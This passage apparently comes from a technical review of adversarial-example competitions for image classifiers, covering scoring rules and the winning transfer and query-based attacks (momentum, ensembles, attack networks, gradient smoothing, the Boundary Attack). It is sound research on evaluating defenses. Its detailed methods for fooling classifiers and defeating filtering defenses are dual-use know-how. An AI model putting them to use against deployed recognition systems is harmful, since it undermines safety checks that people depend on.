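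| | Average | Worst case | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 95.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Defense B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Defense C | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Defense C beats Defense B on the first two measures but scores zero on the third. A defender should prefer C if they expect one attack on each image, but B if they expect attackers to keep trying.

The three scores always come in the same order:

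$$\mathrm{AllOrNothing}(d) \;\le\; \mathrm{WorstCase}(d) \;\le\; \mathrm{Average}(d)$$

If a defense labels a photograph correctly under all attacks, it also labels it correctly under any single attack. The all-or-nothing score therefore cannot be higher than the defense's accuracy against any one attack, including the most damaging one. The second inequality holds because the lowest of a set of numbers cannot be higher than their average.

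It is unclear whether CAAD 2018 used the all-or-nothing score, because two winning teams describe the rules differently. Sharma and colleagues call them nearly identical to the 2017 rules, and name only the larger budget and the tighter limit on computation as relevant differences. Xie and colleagues write that the defense track adopted a new criterion, which they named "all-or-nothing". GeekPwn's results announcement lists the top five teams in each track but gives no scores or scoring formula.

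The scores fit the all-or-nothing rule described by Xie and colleagues better than they fit an average. Xie and colleagues report 50.6% for their own entry and 40.8% for the runner-up, which was TSAIL according to GeekPwn's list. All the other teams scored below 10%, and many below 1%. Sharma and colleagues came third, so their score must have been under 10%. In their own tests on the development images, however, the defense they submitted labelled 63.1% correctly under FGSM, 44.2% under a shortened version of TSAIL's 2017 attack and 42.0% under their own winning attack. Averaging over 48 attackers is unlikely to have produced a single-digit score unless nearly all of them were much stronger than Sharma's team, which won both attack tracks. An all-or-nothing score that low is unsurprising, since different attacks fool a defense on different images.

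Each team may be right about the part of the contest that mattered most to it. Xie and colleagues describe the new criterion only for the defense track, and the attack tracks could have kept the 2017 average. Sharma and colleagues were mainly explaining how the rules shaped their attacks.

The stricter score separated the leading teams much more. In 2017 the top five defenses were within 4.3 points of one another, while in 2018 more than 30 points separated second place from third. The larger budget must have contributed by making strong attacks more damaging. Xie and colleagues rescored the 2017 winner against five attacks, using the 2018 criterion and budget, and it scored 0.04%.

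An all-or-nothing score also depends on the number of attacks. Adding an attack can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, whereas adding a weak attack can raise an average. A score of 50% against 48 attackers is therefore more impressive than 50% against five of them.

The number of attacks matters especially for defenses that use randomness. Suppose a defense alters each image at random before classifying it, and has a 95% chance of getting any given image right, independently for each attack. Its average accuracy will be about 95%, but its chance of getting a photograph right under all 48 attacks is 0.95 to the power of 48, or about 8.5%. A deterministic defense that is right on the same 95% of photographs under every attack scores 95% on both measures. Real results aren't fully independent, since some photographs are harder than others, but random defenses that did well in 2017 still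 risked scoring lower under the new rule.

### The median distance in the AVC

The AVC had no fixed budget, so its organisers scored distances instead of counting correct answers. Brendel and colleagues define the score of a model m as:

$$\mathrm{ModelScore}(m) = \underset{s \in S}{\mathrm{median}}\;\min_{a \in A_5}\;\lVert s - \hat{s}_a(s, m)\rVert_2$$

S is the set of test images, and A₅ is the set of the five best attacks. ŝ_a(s, m) is the image that attack a makes from image s to fool model m, and the double bars stand for the L2 distance. Under AIcrowd's rules, the five attacks were untargeted, so weaker targeted attacks did not affect the score.

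For each photograph, the organisers record the size of the smallest change that fools the model in any of the five attacks. If the attacks succeed with changes of 2.1, 0.9, 3.0, 1.4 and 5.2, the organisers record 0.9. They record 0 if the model mislabels the unaltered photograph, and a large fixed distance if no attack succeeds. The model's score is the median of the recorded distances, so distances of 0, 0.6, 0.9, 2.0 and 7.5 for five photographs give a score of 0.9.

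The numbers are small because the organisers rescaled pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 before measuring distance, according to a copy of the contest's FAQ on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. On this scale, changing every value in a 64 by 64 colour image by one step out of 255 gives a distance of about 0.43. A score of 1 means a typical change of 2.3 steps per value.

The AVC's median score is the L2 budget at which a model's all-or-nothing accuracy falls to 50%. A score of 0.9, for example, means that about half of the photographs withstood all five attacks up to a distance of 0.9. CAAD 2018 instead measured accuracy at a fixed budget. Its winner happened to have an all-or-nothing accuracy of about 50% at a budget of 32, but the two contests' results aren't comparable because the norms, the images and the number of attacks all differ.

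Brendel and colleagues chose the median so that a few extreme images could not distort the result. In the example above, raising the largest distance from 7.5 to 70 would more than quadruple the mean but leave the score at 0.9. A model's score also stays the same if the model becomes more robust on photographs already in the upper half, or less robust on its weakest ones. A model could therefore win even if it were defenseless on 40% of photographs.

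Mistakes on unaltered photographs lower a model's score, because each one adds a zero to the list of distances. If a model mislabels 10% of them, 44% of the remaining photographs have distances below its score. If it mislabels 30%, only 29% do. A model that mislabels more than half scores zero, however robust it is on the rest. Designers therefore had to balance ordinary accuracy against robustness, but they could give up a fair amount of accuracy if the remaining photographs became much harder to attack.

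An attack's score was the median distance over all test images and the five best models, and a lower score was better:

$$\mathrm{AttackScore}(a) = \underset{s \in S,\; m \in M_5}{\mathrm{median}}\;\lVert s - \hat{s}_a(s, m)\rVert_2$$

Before the formula was published, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Untargeted Attack Track* told entrants that smaller changes "on average" would earn a better score. The formula used a median instead of a mean, which made a considerable difference to attacks that sometimes failed. Each failure was replaced by a grey image, usually very far from the original, so a few failures would have raised a mean sharply. With the median, an attack could fail completely against two of the five models and still get a reasonable score, because its results against the other three would make up 60% of the list. Its score would be the distance that 83% of those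 results fall below.

The AVC also penalized crashes more heavily than the 2017 contest. If a model returned an error on a valid image, that image counted as a successful adversarial example, so defenders were responsible for making their programs reliable.

### Choosing the top five

Both AVC formulas were circular: to score a model, the organisers needed the five best attacks, but to find those they needed the five best models. As a result, the leaderboard could cycle during the contest. Suppose attack X fools only models of type P, and attack Y fools only models of type Q. While the leading models are all type P, X scores well and Y scores badly. Type Q models then do well against attacks like X and take the lead. Y now becomes the better attack, and type P models can regain the lead.

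The organisers kept the opponents fixed between rounds, so every submission faced the same five. In their proposal, Brendel and colleagues planned to start with the baseline programs as the top five and choose new ones every two weeks. Instead, they held two development rounds to choose new opponents and then a final evaluation. A team could climb the leaderboard by tuning its model to five particular attacks, but it could not count on facing them in the final.

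The final evaluation avoided the circularity by starting from all submissions, without relying on an earlier top five. To avoid the 925 days of computation in their example of 100 attacks and 100 models, the organisers held elimination rounds:

1. Every attack faced every model on 10 images. The better half of the attacks and the better half of the models went through.
2. The remaining programs faced one another on 20 images, and again half of each went through.
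3. The organisers repeated this until 10 attacks and 10 models were left.
4. These faced one another on the full set of images, which determined the top five of each.

Brendel and colleagues put the maximum for the same example at 82 days. Most of the saving comes from using few images while many programs remain. At 1,000 queries per image, the first round needs 100 million queries, and the second needs 50 million because it has a quarter as many pairings but twice as many images. The last stage needs 20 million for 200 images. At 40 milliseconds per query, these three stages take about 79 days, and the rounds in between take the rest. The development rounds used 200 secret images for the last stage, and the final used 500.

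Brendel and colleagues acknowledge that 10 images give only a very rough estimate of a score. This probably had little effect on the top of the ranking, because a program that belonged among the best five of 100 would have had to fall below fiftieth place to be eliminated in the first round. Programs nearer the middle could easily have been eliminated by bad luck, but they were unlikely to win.

A more serious limitation is that the procedure eliminated attacks that worked well against only one model. An attack that reliably fooled the leading model with tiny changes but did badly against every other model would get good results on only a fifth of the pairs in its attack score, and the median would not reflect them. It would probably not get past the early rounds, when the leading model was one of dozens of opponents. The leading model's final score would then come from five attacks that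 worked well on models in general, and its weakness would not show. Although attacks could query the model they faced, the scoring gave teams little reason to design an attack for one model.

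## The winning attacks that could not query their targets

Attackers in the NIPS 2017 contest and CAAD 2018 had to fool classifiers they could neither inspect nor query, so they used transfer attacks. Extra steps strengthen an attack but often make it transfer less well, a trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues had described. Most of the winning teams looked for ways to take many steps without fitting the image too closely to their own networks.

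### The momentum iterative method

TSAIL, the Tsinghua University team that won both attack tracks in 2017, modified the basic iterative method, which uses each gradient for one step and then discards it. TSAIL's version keeps a running total of the gradients, g, and moves each pixel value according to the sign of that total:

$$g_0 = 0, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

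The method divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because gradients varied a lot in size from step to step. The decay factor μ determines how much of the earlier total carries over. When μ is 0, the method becomes the basic iterative method. When μ is 1, the value TSAIL used, g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, so the total change to the image cannot exceed the budget.

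Suppose the budget is 16 and the attack takes 10 steps of 1.6. Over the first four steps, the gradient at one pixel is 5, 4, −3 and 2, in arbitrary units. The basic iterative method moves the pixel value up, up, down and up, a net change of 3.2. The momentum method uses the running totals, which are 5, 9, 6 and 8. These are all positive, so it moves the value up four times, a change of 6.4.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain why this helps an image transfer. Different networks draw similar decision boundaries around a photograph, but each has small regions where it alone goes wrong. An attack that follows every new gradient can end up in one of these regions, and the image then fools only that network. A direction built up over several steps is more likely to lead past them. The team measured successive steps and found that they pointed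 in more similar directions with momentum than without. They also offered the simpler explanation that steps in similar directions add up to a larger L2 change within the same budget, as in the pixel example, and that larger changes may transfer better. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a steadier direction both makes the attack more likely to pass those regions and produces a larger change.

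The team tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven of its networks classified correctly. It made adversarial examples on Inception v3 with a budget of 16, using 10 steps for the two iterative methods. The table shows the share of these examples that each network mislabelled. The last column gives results for the network that Tramèr and colleagues released after the first development round.

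| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Released Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Momentum iterative method | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

The basic iterative method always fooled the network it attacked, but its examples transferred to other networks less often than those of a single-step attack. Adding momentum roughly doubled its transfer rates without reducing its success on the attacked network. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, the basic method's transfer rate gradually fell, while the momentum method's stayed high. Among decay factors from 0 to 2, transfer peaked at about 1. But even the momentum method rarely fooled the released network when its examples were made on a single source network.

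### Attacking eight networks together

To improve transfer further, TSAIL attacked several networks at once. A classifier first computes a score for each category, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. TSAIL took a weighted average of the networks' logits and computed the loss from that:

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

An attacker can also average the probabilities or the losses, but Dong and colleagues found that both transferred less well than averaging the logits. They attacked three ordinary networks and tested the images on a fourth. With the momentum method, Inception v3 as the fourth network misclassified 87.9% of images made with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

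A likely reason is that the loss is almost flat where a network is very confident of the correct label. When losses are averaged, the networks the attack has not yet fooled therefore contribute the smallest gradients, and those it has already fooled contribute the largest. Averaging logits avoids this because the error signal passes back to every network in proportion to its fixed weight.

The contest entry used four ordinary networks and four adversarially trained ones. Seven had equal weight, and the eighth, an Inception v3 with single-step adversarial training, had a quarter of that weight. With 10 steps and a decay factor of 1, the attack caused errors on an average of 78.2% of images across the defenses, compared with 34.6% for the FGSM baseline.

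The released network was among the eight. To test an attacker who did not have it, Dong and colleagues attacked the other six networks in their study for 20 steps with a budget of 16. The resulting images fooled the released network 23.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% without momentum. If a defender had trained such a network and kept it private, it would still have labelled more than three-quarters of these images correctly. The winning attack was therefore much less effective against a private network of this kind than its contest score suggests.

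### Random transformations and smoothed gradients

Sangxia Huang, who finished less than half a point behind TSAIL, tried to make his images work even after someone had moved or distorted them slightly. His attack looks for the altered image x' that solves

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[J\big(f_i(T_\theta(x')),\, \hat{y}\big)\Big]$$

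Here f_i is one of k networks, ŷ is the label an ordinary classifier gives the original photograph, and T_θ is a random projective transformation, which can turn, stretch or tilt a picture as if the camera had moved a little. Huang could not compute the average over all transformations, so at each step he drew a few at random and averaged their gradients. He also added random noise to the image before computing the gradients, an idea from Tramèr and colleagues.

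Huang attacked seven networks and tested the resulting images on three others, using 18,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 16. Kurakin and colleagues report that the attack fooled an ordinary Inception v4 on 91.7% of images and two Inception v3 networks with ensemble adversarial training on 62.8% and 58.1%. When TSAIL tested its attack on the same two adversarially trained networks, holding out each in turn, the rates were 37.6% and 40.3%. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because Huang required only Inception v3 to have classified the original photographs correctly, so his figures include some ordinary mistakes by the other networks.

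The fifth-placed team used a different method to similar effect. Its code release, toshi-k's *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, describes attacking only three networks for 15 steps and smoothing the gradient across neighbouring pixels before each step. Neighbouring pixels then tend to change together, so the pattern depends less on the exact position of each pixel.

| Rank | Team | Average error rate caused | Lowest error rate in any defense | Main idea |
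|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% | Momentum |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% | Random transformations |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% | Network trained in advance |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% | Smoothed gradient |
| 44 | FGSM baseline | 34.6% | 1.7% | Single step |

The averages are close together, but the lowest error rates each attack caused in any defense fall into two groups. Every defense mislabelled at least a third of the images from Huang and toshi-k, while at least one mislabelled fewer than 14% of TSAIL's. Many of the leading defenses altered the image before classifying it, which probably disrupted finely tuned patterns more than those built to survive small shifts. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose fourth-placed defense began with a smoothing filter, noted that the contest's best smoothed adversarial examples could fool defenses like his 50 to 60% of the time. Few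 of the 145 attacks averaged in a defense's score were as strong, so a defense could rank highly despite this weakness.

### A network trained to make the changes

The team iwiwi, from Preferred Networks, did most of its computation before the contest's clock started. Its three members trained a neural network that takes a photograph and returns the changes to make to it. This kind of program is called an adversarial transformation network, or attack network for short. During training, the classifier f stays fixed and the weights θ_a of the attack network a change so as to maximise

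$$\sum_{x} J\Big(f\big(\mathrm{Clip}(x + a(x;\theta_a))\big),\, y\Big)$$

Akiba describes the training loop in *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition*. The attack network alters a photograph, and an existing classifier labels the result. The program then computes how each pixel of the altered image affects the classifier's loss, traces that effect back through the attack network, and adjusts its weights. The team ran this loop on 128 graphics processors against eight public classifiers, including the released network.

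Two additions adapted the attack network to the contest. It had 13 sets of outputs, one for each whole-number budget from 4 to 16, because the right pattern for a small budget is not just a fainter copy of the pattern for a large one. It also received the released network's gradient as an extra input. The attack therefore needed one gradient computation per image, while TSAIL's needed 80.

The attack network flattened fine textures, such as a panda's fur, and added lines resembling the edges of jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers then labeled the images "jigsaw puzzle", one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, whatever the photograph showed. The team had not planned this. They had trained the network only to cause wrong answers of any kind, but a single pattern that pushes many different pictures into the same category is an efficient way to do that.

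Akiba reports that the attack came first in a participant's PageRank-style analysis, which gave more weight to success against strong defenses. He suggests that it was hard to defend against because it was so unlike the other attacks. This is plausible, since teams had mostly prepared for attacks that follow gradients step by step. But once defenders knew about the jigsaw pattern, they could look for it, and at least one team did the following year.

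### Why targeted attacks hardly transferred

The best targeted attack of 2017, also from TSAIL, produced the chosen label on 40.2% of images. Huang's attack scored 36.9%, the FatFingers team's 36.8%, and the best baseline 20.0%.

Before the final, FatFingers made targeted adversarial examples on single networks, taking 10 steps on 1,000 images, and tested them on other networks. The attacks usually produced the chosen label on the network used to make them, even if it was adversarially trained. On other networks they lowered accuracy but almost never produced the chosen label. A non-targeted attack only has to push the image out of the region where a network gives the correct label, and any of the 999 wrong labels will do. A targeted attack has to move the image into the region for one particular label, and the direction of that region may differ between networks even where the boundary of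 the correct label's region is similar.

An attack could score 40% with almost no transfer. If it produced the chosen label 90% of the time on the networks it includes, and never on others, it would score 40% if 44% of the defenses consisted of those networks. Many of the real defenses combined several networks, so they did not divide this neatly, but the leading teams all concentrated on producing the chosen label on networks they already had.

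TSAIL changed its update rule for this purpose. In the targeted version, it divided each gradient by its standard deviation, added the result to the running total, rounded the total to whole numbers and limited these to between −2 and 2. A pixel value with a total of 0.3 does not change, one with 0.8 moves by one unit, and one with 5 moves by two, whereas the sign rule would move all three equally far. The finer steps let the attack leave unimportant pixels unchanged. When the budget was 8 or more, the released network and the ordinary Inception v3 each had a weight of 4/11, and three other adversarially trained networks shared the remaining 3/11.

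FatFingers found that when attacking several networks at once, averaging their losses produced the target label more often for a given number of steps than averaging their probabilities. Averaging probabilities can leave too little pressure on a network that gives the target label a low probability. Suppose one network gives the label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The average is 0.45, and the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that, is only 0.8. Averaging the two networks' losses instead gives 3.5, nearly all of it from the second network, and the gradient with respect to that network's target logit is about 450 times as large.

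TSAIL's non-targeted tests had usually shown the opposite, with averaged losses slightly less effective than averaged probabilities. The results are compatible because a non-targeted attack tries to raise the loss, so averaging losses gives more weight to the networks it has already fooled. In a targeted attack, averaging losses gives more weight to the networks not yet fooled.

FatFingers also changed the set of networks as the attack went on. It gave each network a switch, δ, for each step:

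$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_{tk}\, \nabla_x J_k(x_t, y^{*})\Big)\Big\}$$

Here y* is the target label and M is the number of networks. The attack sets δ to 0 for any network whose loss is already small and spends the time saved on the others. This helped considerably within the time limit because adversarially trained networks needed more steps than ordinary ones, as in Huang's tests. The team could also fix the number of steps for each network in advance.

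The methods that had helped non-targeted attacks were of little use in targeted ones. Huang dropped his random transformations because they sharply reduced success even on the networks under attack. The networks still misclassified the altered images, but usually not as the chosen label. toshi-k kept a mild form of gradient smoothing and found that it sometimes made the targeted attack worse.

### The non-targeted winners of CAAD 2018

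Sharma and colleagues won the non-targeted track of CAAD 2018 by doubling the changes that an existing attack network made. The network was almost certainly iwiwi's, because iwiwi had published the trained weights in *nips17 adversarial attack* and the network they used, like iwiwi's, made classifiers choose "jigsaw puzzle".

Doubling works because a non-targeted attack can succeed with any wrong answer. Once a change has pushed an image over a decision boundary, going further in the same direction will usually move it further from the correct class. In a targeted attack, doubling could push the image past the target class and into another.

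Before submitting, the team compared its entry with FGSM and with the seven-step version of TSAIL's attack, using the 1,000 development images and a budget of 32. The table gives the share of images that each classifier mislabelled. The last two columns cover experimental defenses from the same team: the filter that keeps two bits of each pixel value, and a defense that resizes the image at random and replaces a tenth of its values.

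| | NASNet | 2017 winner | 2017 runner-up | Two-digit filter | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 10.7% | 22.2% |
| FGSM | 33.9% | 18.6% | 14.6% | 26.7% | 46.2% |
| Momentum, 7 steps | 92.9% | 69.9% | 71.5% | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| Attack network, doubled | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 66.7% |

The two best defenses of 2017 had labelled over 92% of adversarial images correctly in their own contest, but here they failed on practically every image. Part of the reason is the doubled budget. Another is that the networks used to build the attacks included two of the four classifiers in the winning defense and the only one in the runner-up. NASNet was not among those networks and also failed on every image, so the attack network did transfer to an unseen ordinary classifier.

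Only the random-replacement defense resisted the attack network at all, but it mislabelled 22.2% of the unaltered photographs. The team instead submitted a version of the two-digit filter with added noise and a rule aimed at its own attack. If the most likely label was "jigsaw puzzle", the rule returned the second most likely label. On the development images, this rule raised accuracy against the attack network from 23.8% to 42.0% but did not change accuracy against the other two attacks.

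Attack networks also took second and third place. Xiaoyi Dong, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu (2018), in *Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network*, describe both entries, which came from the University of Science and Technology of China. They trained their own networks instead of reusing iwiwi's. For the second-placed entry, they used a loss based on the two highest probabilities a classifier gives:

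$$\ell = \begin{cases} P_1 - P_2 & \text{if the most likely label is still the original one} \\ P_2 - P_1 & \text{if it has changed} \end{cases}$$

P₁ is the highest probability and P₂ the second highest. Training lowers this loss, which narrows the original label's lead over its nearest rival until the classifier changes its label, and then widens the wrong label's lead. The team attacked ten classifiers and stopped the loss from falling below −0.9 for any of them, so a classifier that already gave a wrong label a very high probability stopped influencing the training. FatFingers had similarly switched off networks that no longer needed attention.

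The third-place entry used a different loss, which rewarded the attack network for changing the features a classifier computes just before it chooses a label.

In both entries, the team added random noise to each altered image before the classifiers saw it during training, so the changes had to work despite the noise. To measure the effect, the team trained attack networks against Inception v3 alone with a budget of 16. With the second-placed entry's loss but no noise, the images fooled two unseen, adversarially trained networks into changing their labels 58% and 47% of the time. With noise, the rates rose to 83% and 80%. The momentum method, also using only Inception v3, had rates of 13% and 11%.

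Resizing the images weakened the attack network much more than the momentum method. Xiaoyi Dong and colleagues enlarged, shrank and restored each altered image before classifying it. The attack network's success rate on an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 fell from 93% to 34%, while the momentum method's fell from 38% to 25%. On Inception v3, the network under attack, the momentum method succeeded more often than the attack network, at 63% to 54%. Preparing the images with noise had helped them withstand noise but gave them little protection against resizing.

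The team also found that its attack network did poorly at budgets of 2 to 6. It overtook the momentum method on an unseen network at budgets above 8, and succeeded on nearly every image at the largest budgets. This may help explain why iwiwi came fourth in 2017, when budgets ran from 4 to 16, and why attack networks took the top three places when the budget was 32.

### Smoothed gradients in the targeted track

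Sharma and colleagues had no suitable attack network for the targeted track and lacked the computing power to train one, so they started from TSAIL's targeted attack. They combined random resizing and padding, an idea from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, with a Gaussian filter that blurs the gradient. The filter replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it:

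$$\tilde{\nabla}_t = W * \nabla_x J\big(R(x_t),\, y^{*}\big)$$

R is the random resizing, W is the filter, and the asterisk between W and the gradient stands for the averaging. If three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, −1 and 2, and the weights are a quarter, a half and a quarter, the middle value becomes 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75. The middle pixel now moves in the same direction as its neighbours.

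The next table gives the share of the 1,000 development images on which each version produced the chosen label, with 10 steps and a budget of 32.

| | Released network (attacked) | NASNet | 2017 winner | 2017 runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With gradient smoothing | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
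| With both | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Smoothing raised the attack's success rate against the 2017 winning defense from zero to 62.9% and lowered it by only five points against the released network. Resizing alone lowered success against the released network by almost 70 points and raised it little elsewhere within 10 steps. The team submitted a combination of the two, with resizing at only half of the steps. It also replaced Inception v3 with a fifth adversarially trained network because it expected few defenders to use the ordinary one. The result against the runner-up defense calls for some caution because that defense applied the same resizing operation.

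More steps could not replace the smoothing or the resizing. Without either, TSAIL's attack produced the chosen label on 0% of images against the 2017 winner and 0.52% against NASNet after 1,000 steps. With random resizing and the same 1,000 steps, the rate against the winner was 68.9%, but this took about a hundred times as long as the rules allowed. With smoothing, the attack reached almost the same rate in 10 steps.

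Sharma and colleagues called the effect poorly understood. A few months later, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) offered an explanation in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They split each change into components, from gradual shifts across the image (low frequencies) to sharp differences between adjacent pixels (high frequencies), and let the attack use only some of them. Low frequencies worked better than the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen ones, so the benefit did not come only from having fewer possibilities to search. The benefit appeared against adversarially trained networks and the filters placed in front of them, but not in non-targeted transfer between ordinary networks. They concluded that the defenses had relied on adversarial changes being fine-grained.

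When Sharma, Ding and Brubaker built their low-frequency targeted attacks without the defended classifier, the attacks failed to transfer to it in 10 steps. Smoothing therefore probably contributed to the 62.9% against the 2017 winner mainly by getting the change through the part of the defense that cleaned the image, since the classifiers behind that part were ones the attack had been built on. The 29.6% on NASNet is better evidence of transfer, because the attack did not include that network.

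Other 2018 teams stayed closer to the previous year's methods. *Iterative Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Zhang and Yu, 2018) describes the entry that came fifth in the targeted track. The entry averaged losses and switched networks on and off as FatFingers had, and all six of its networks had been in Huang's 2017 attack.

Later research suggests that the time limits had made targeted transfer look harder than it was. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Zhao, Liu and Larson found in 2021 that researchers had overestimated the difficulty because they stopped their attacks after a few steps. Even the basic iterative method transferred well when given enough steps and combined with simple techniques for improving transfer. Zhao, Liu and Larson also replaced the usual loss, which levels off once the attacker's own network is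 nearly certain of the target, with the target label's logit. The logit can keep rising after that point, so further steps can still improve the attack.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tested this attack on 1,000 images from the 2017 contest, altering them using one network and testing them on another. For one pair of networks, the attack produced the chosen label on 31.4% of images after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. For the hardest pair shown, it reached only 1.3% after 300 steps. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that a further refinement reached 78.8% from one ordinary network to another at a budget of 16, and 44.8% at a budget of 8.

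In 2017, roughly two-fifths of the attacks averaged to score each defense were targeted. Attacks had five seconds per image, so nearly all the targeted ones stopped long before they could have transferred to another model.

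## The winning attacks that could query their targets

Attacks in the AVC could query their target 1,000 times per photograph to find a small adversarial change, and each query returned only a label. The Boundary Attack, one of the organisers' baselines, was designed for label-only queries. Programs that used it or a close variant took four of the six top-three places in the two attack tracks.

### The Boundary Attack

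Most attacks start from the original photograph and change it until the label is wrong. The attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) instead starts from an image that already has a wrong label and brings it closer to the photograph while keeping the label wrong. In a non-targeted attack, the starting image is random noise. In a targeted attack, it is a picture that the model already assigns to the target class.

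Let x be the photograph, x̃ the current image and d the distance between them. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random noise pattern η and scale it to a small fraction δ of the distance d.
2. Add the noise to the current image, then rescale the total change so that the distance to the photograph is still d. This is a sideways step.
3. Move a small fraction ε of the distance towards the photograph.
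4. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

Together, the first three steps produce this candidate:

$$x' = x + (1-\varepsilon)\, d\; \frac{\tilde{x} + \eta - x}{\lVert \tilde{x} + \eta - x\rVert_2}, \qquad \lVert \eta \rVert_2 = \delta d$$

The full version also queries the model after the sideways step. Up close, a decision boundary is almost flat, so about half the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side of it. If far fewer do, the attack reduces δ. It adjusts ε in a similar way and has converged when ε approaches zero.

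The Boundary Attack uses only labels, so gradient masking does not stop it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge tested it on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defense that makes a network so confident that its gradients vanish. FGSM failed against these networks. On the network trained to read handwritten digits, the Boundary Attack needed a median squared change of 0.0042 per pixel value, only slightly more than the 0.0036 needed without distillation.

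The drawback is that the attack needs many queries. Against an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it used about 1.2 million per image before it converged. Many of those queries went into refinements too small to see. In one example, the attack turned a picture of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat that the model still labelled as a Dalmatian. No trace of the dog remained after about 10,000 queries, which is still ten times what the AVC allowed.

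### Why random steps need so many queries

Every change the Boundary Attack makes is a combination of the starting difference and the noise patterns it has kept. After 1,000 queries it has kept at most 1,000 patterns, while a Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 values. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and its nearest point lies at a distance D from the photograph. With k random patterns in n dimensions, the smallest combination that reaches the boundary typically has a length of

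$$D\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}} = D\sqrt{\frac{12{,}288}{1{,}000}} \approx 3.5\,D$$

Even a perfect combination of all 1,000 patterns would therefore leave the image about 3.5 times as far from the photograph as necessary. The real attack does worse, because it rejects many patterns and cannot choose the best weights for the rest. Real boundaries are curved, so this factor is only approximate. But an attack can save queries by starting in a better direction or by drawing its noise from a smaller set of promising patterns.

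### Ranks and scores

Brendel and colleagues give the ranks of the top three teams in each track but not their scores. AIcrowd's leaderboard for the untargeted track lists the five best scores (1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293) without names. The table matches these scores to teams by rank, which assumes that the leaderboard shows the final round. TJUMM, the group behind team Degurechaff, reports that the team came fourth in both tracks with an iterative transfer attack and a method for removing unnecessary noise.

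| Team | Untargeted rank | Probable untargeted score | Targeted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| JeromeR (Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, LIVIA, Montreal) | 1 | 1.600 | 3 |
| csy530216 (Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, Tsinghua University) | 2 | 1.639 | – |
| Petuum-CMU (Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University) | 3 | 2.124 | 1 |
| Degurechaff (Yucheng Shi and Siyu Wang) | 4 | 2.224 | 4 |
| ttbrunner (Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, fortiss, Munich) | – | – | 2 |

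Lower scores are better. A score of 1.6 corresponds to a typical change of 3.7 steps out of 255 in each pixel value. The first two teams' scores were about 2% apart, although their methods shared little except a final walk along the boundary. The third-placed attack, whose published outline includes no such walk, needed changes about a third larger.

### Directions from surrogate models

Rony and Hafemann used surrogate models, networks the attacker holds and uses in place of the target, to choose the direction of each change. They then queried the target to find how far to go in that direction. They ran two gradient-based attacks on each surrogate. One was a version of FGSM that follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. The other was Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), a fast search for the smallest L2 change that Rony, Hafemann and colleagues describe in *Decoupling Direction and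 Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018).

They kept only the direction g of each resulting change, scaled to length 1. The program then queried the target model with x + λg, increasing λ exponentially from a small value until the label changed. It then used a binary search to narrow down the λ at which this happened.

For example, suppose λ starts at 0.1 and doubles until the label first changes at 3.2, which takes six queries. Seven more queries, each halving the interval between 1.6 and 3.2, locate the boundary to within about 0.01. The team had 11 surrogates and so 22 directions, which at 13 queries each comes to 286. The program could then use the remaining 700 or so for a Boundary Attack, starting from the closest image found.

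An ordinary transfer attack fails if a change just large enough to fool the surrogate is slightly too small to fool the target. Here, if the two models matched poorly, the attack only had to move the image farther, and it needed just one good direction out of 22.

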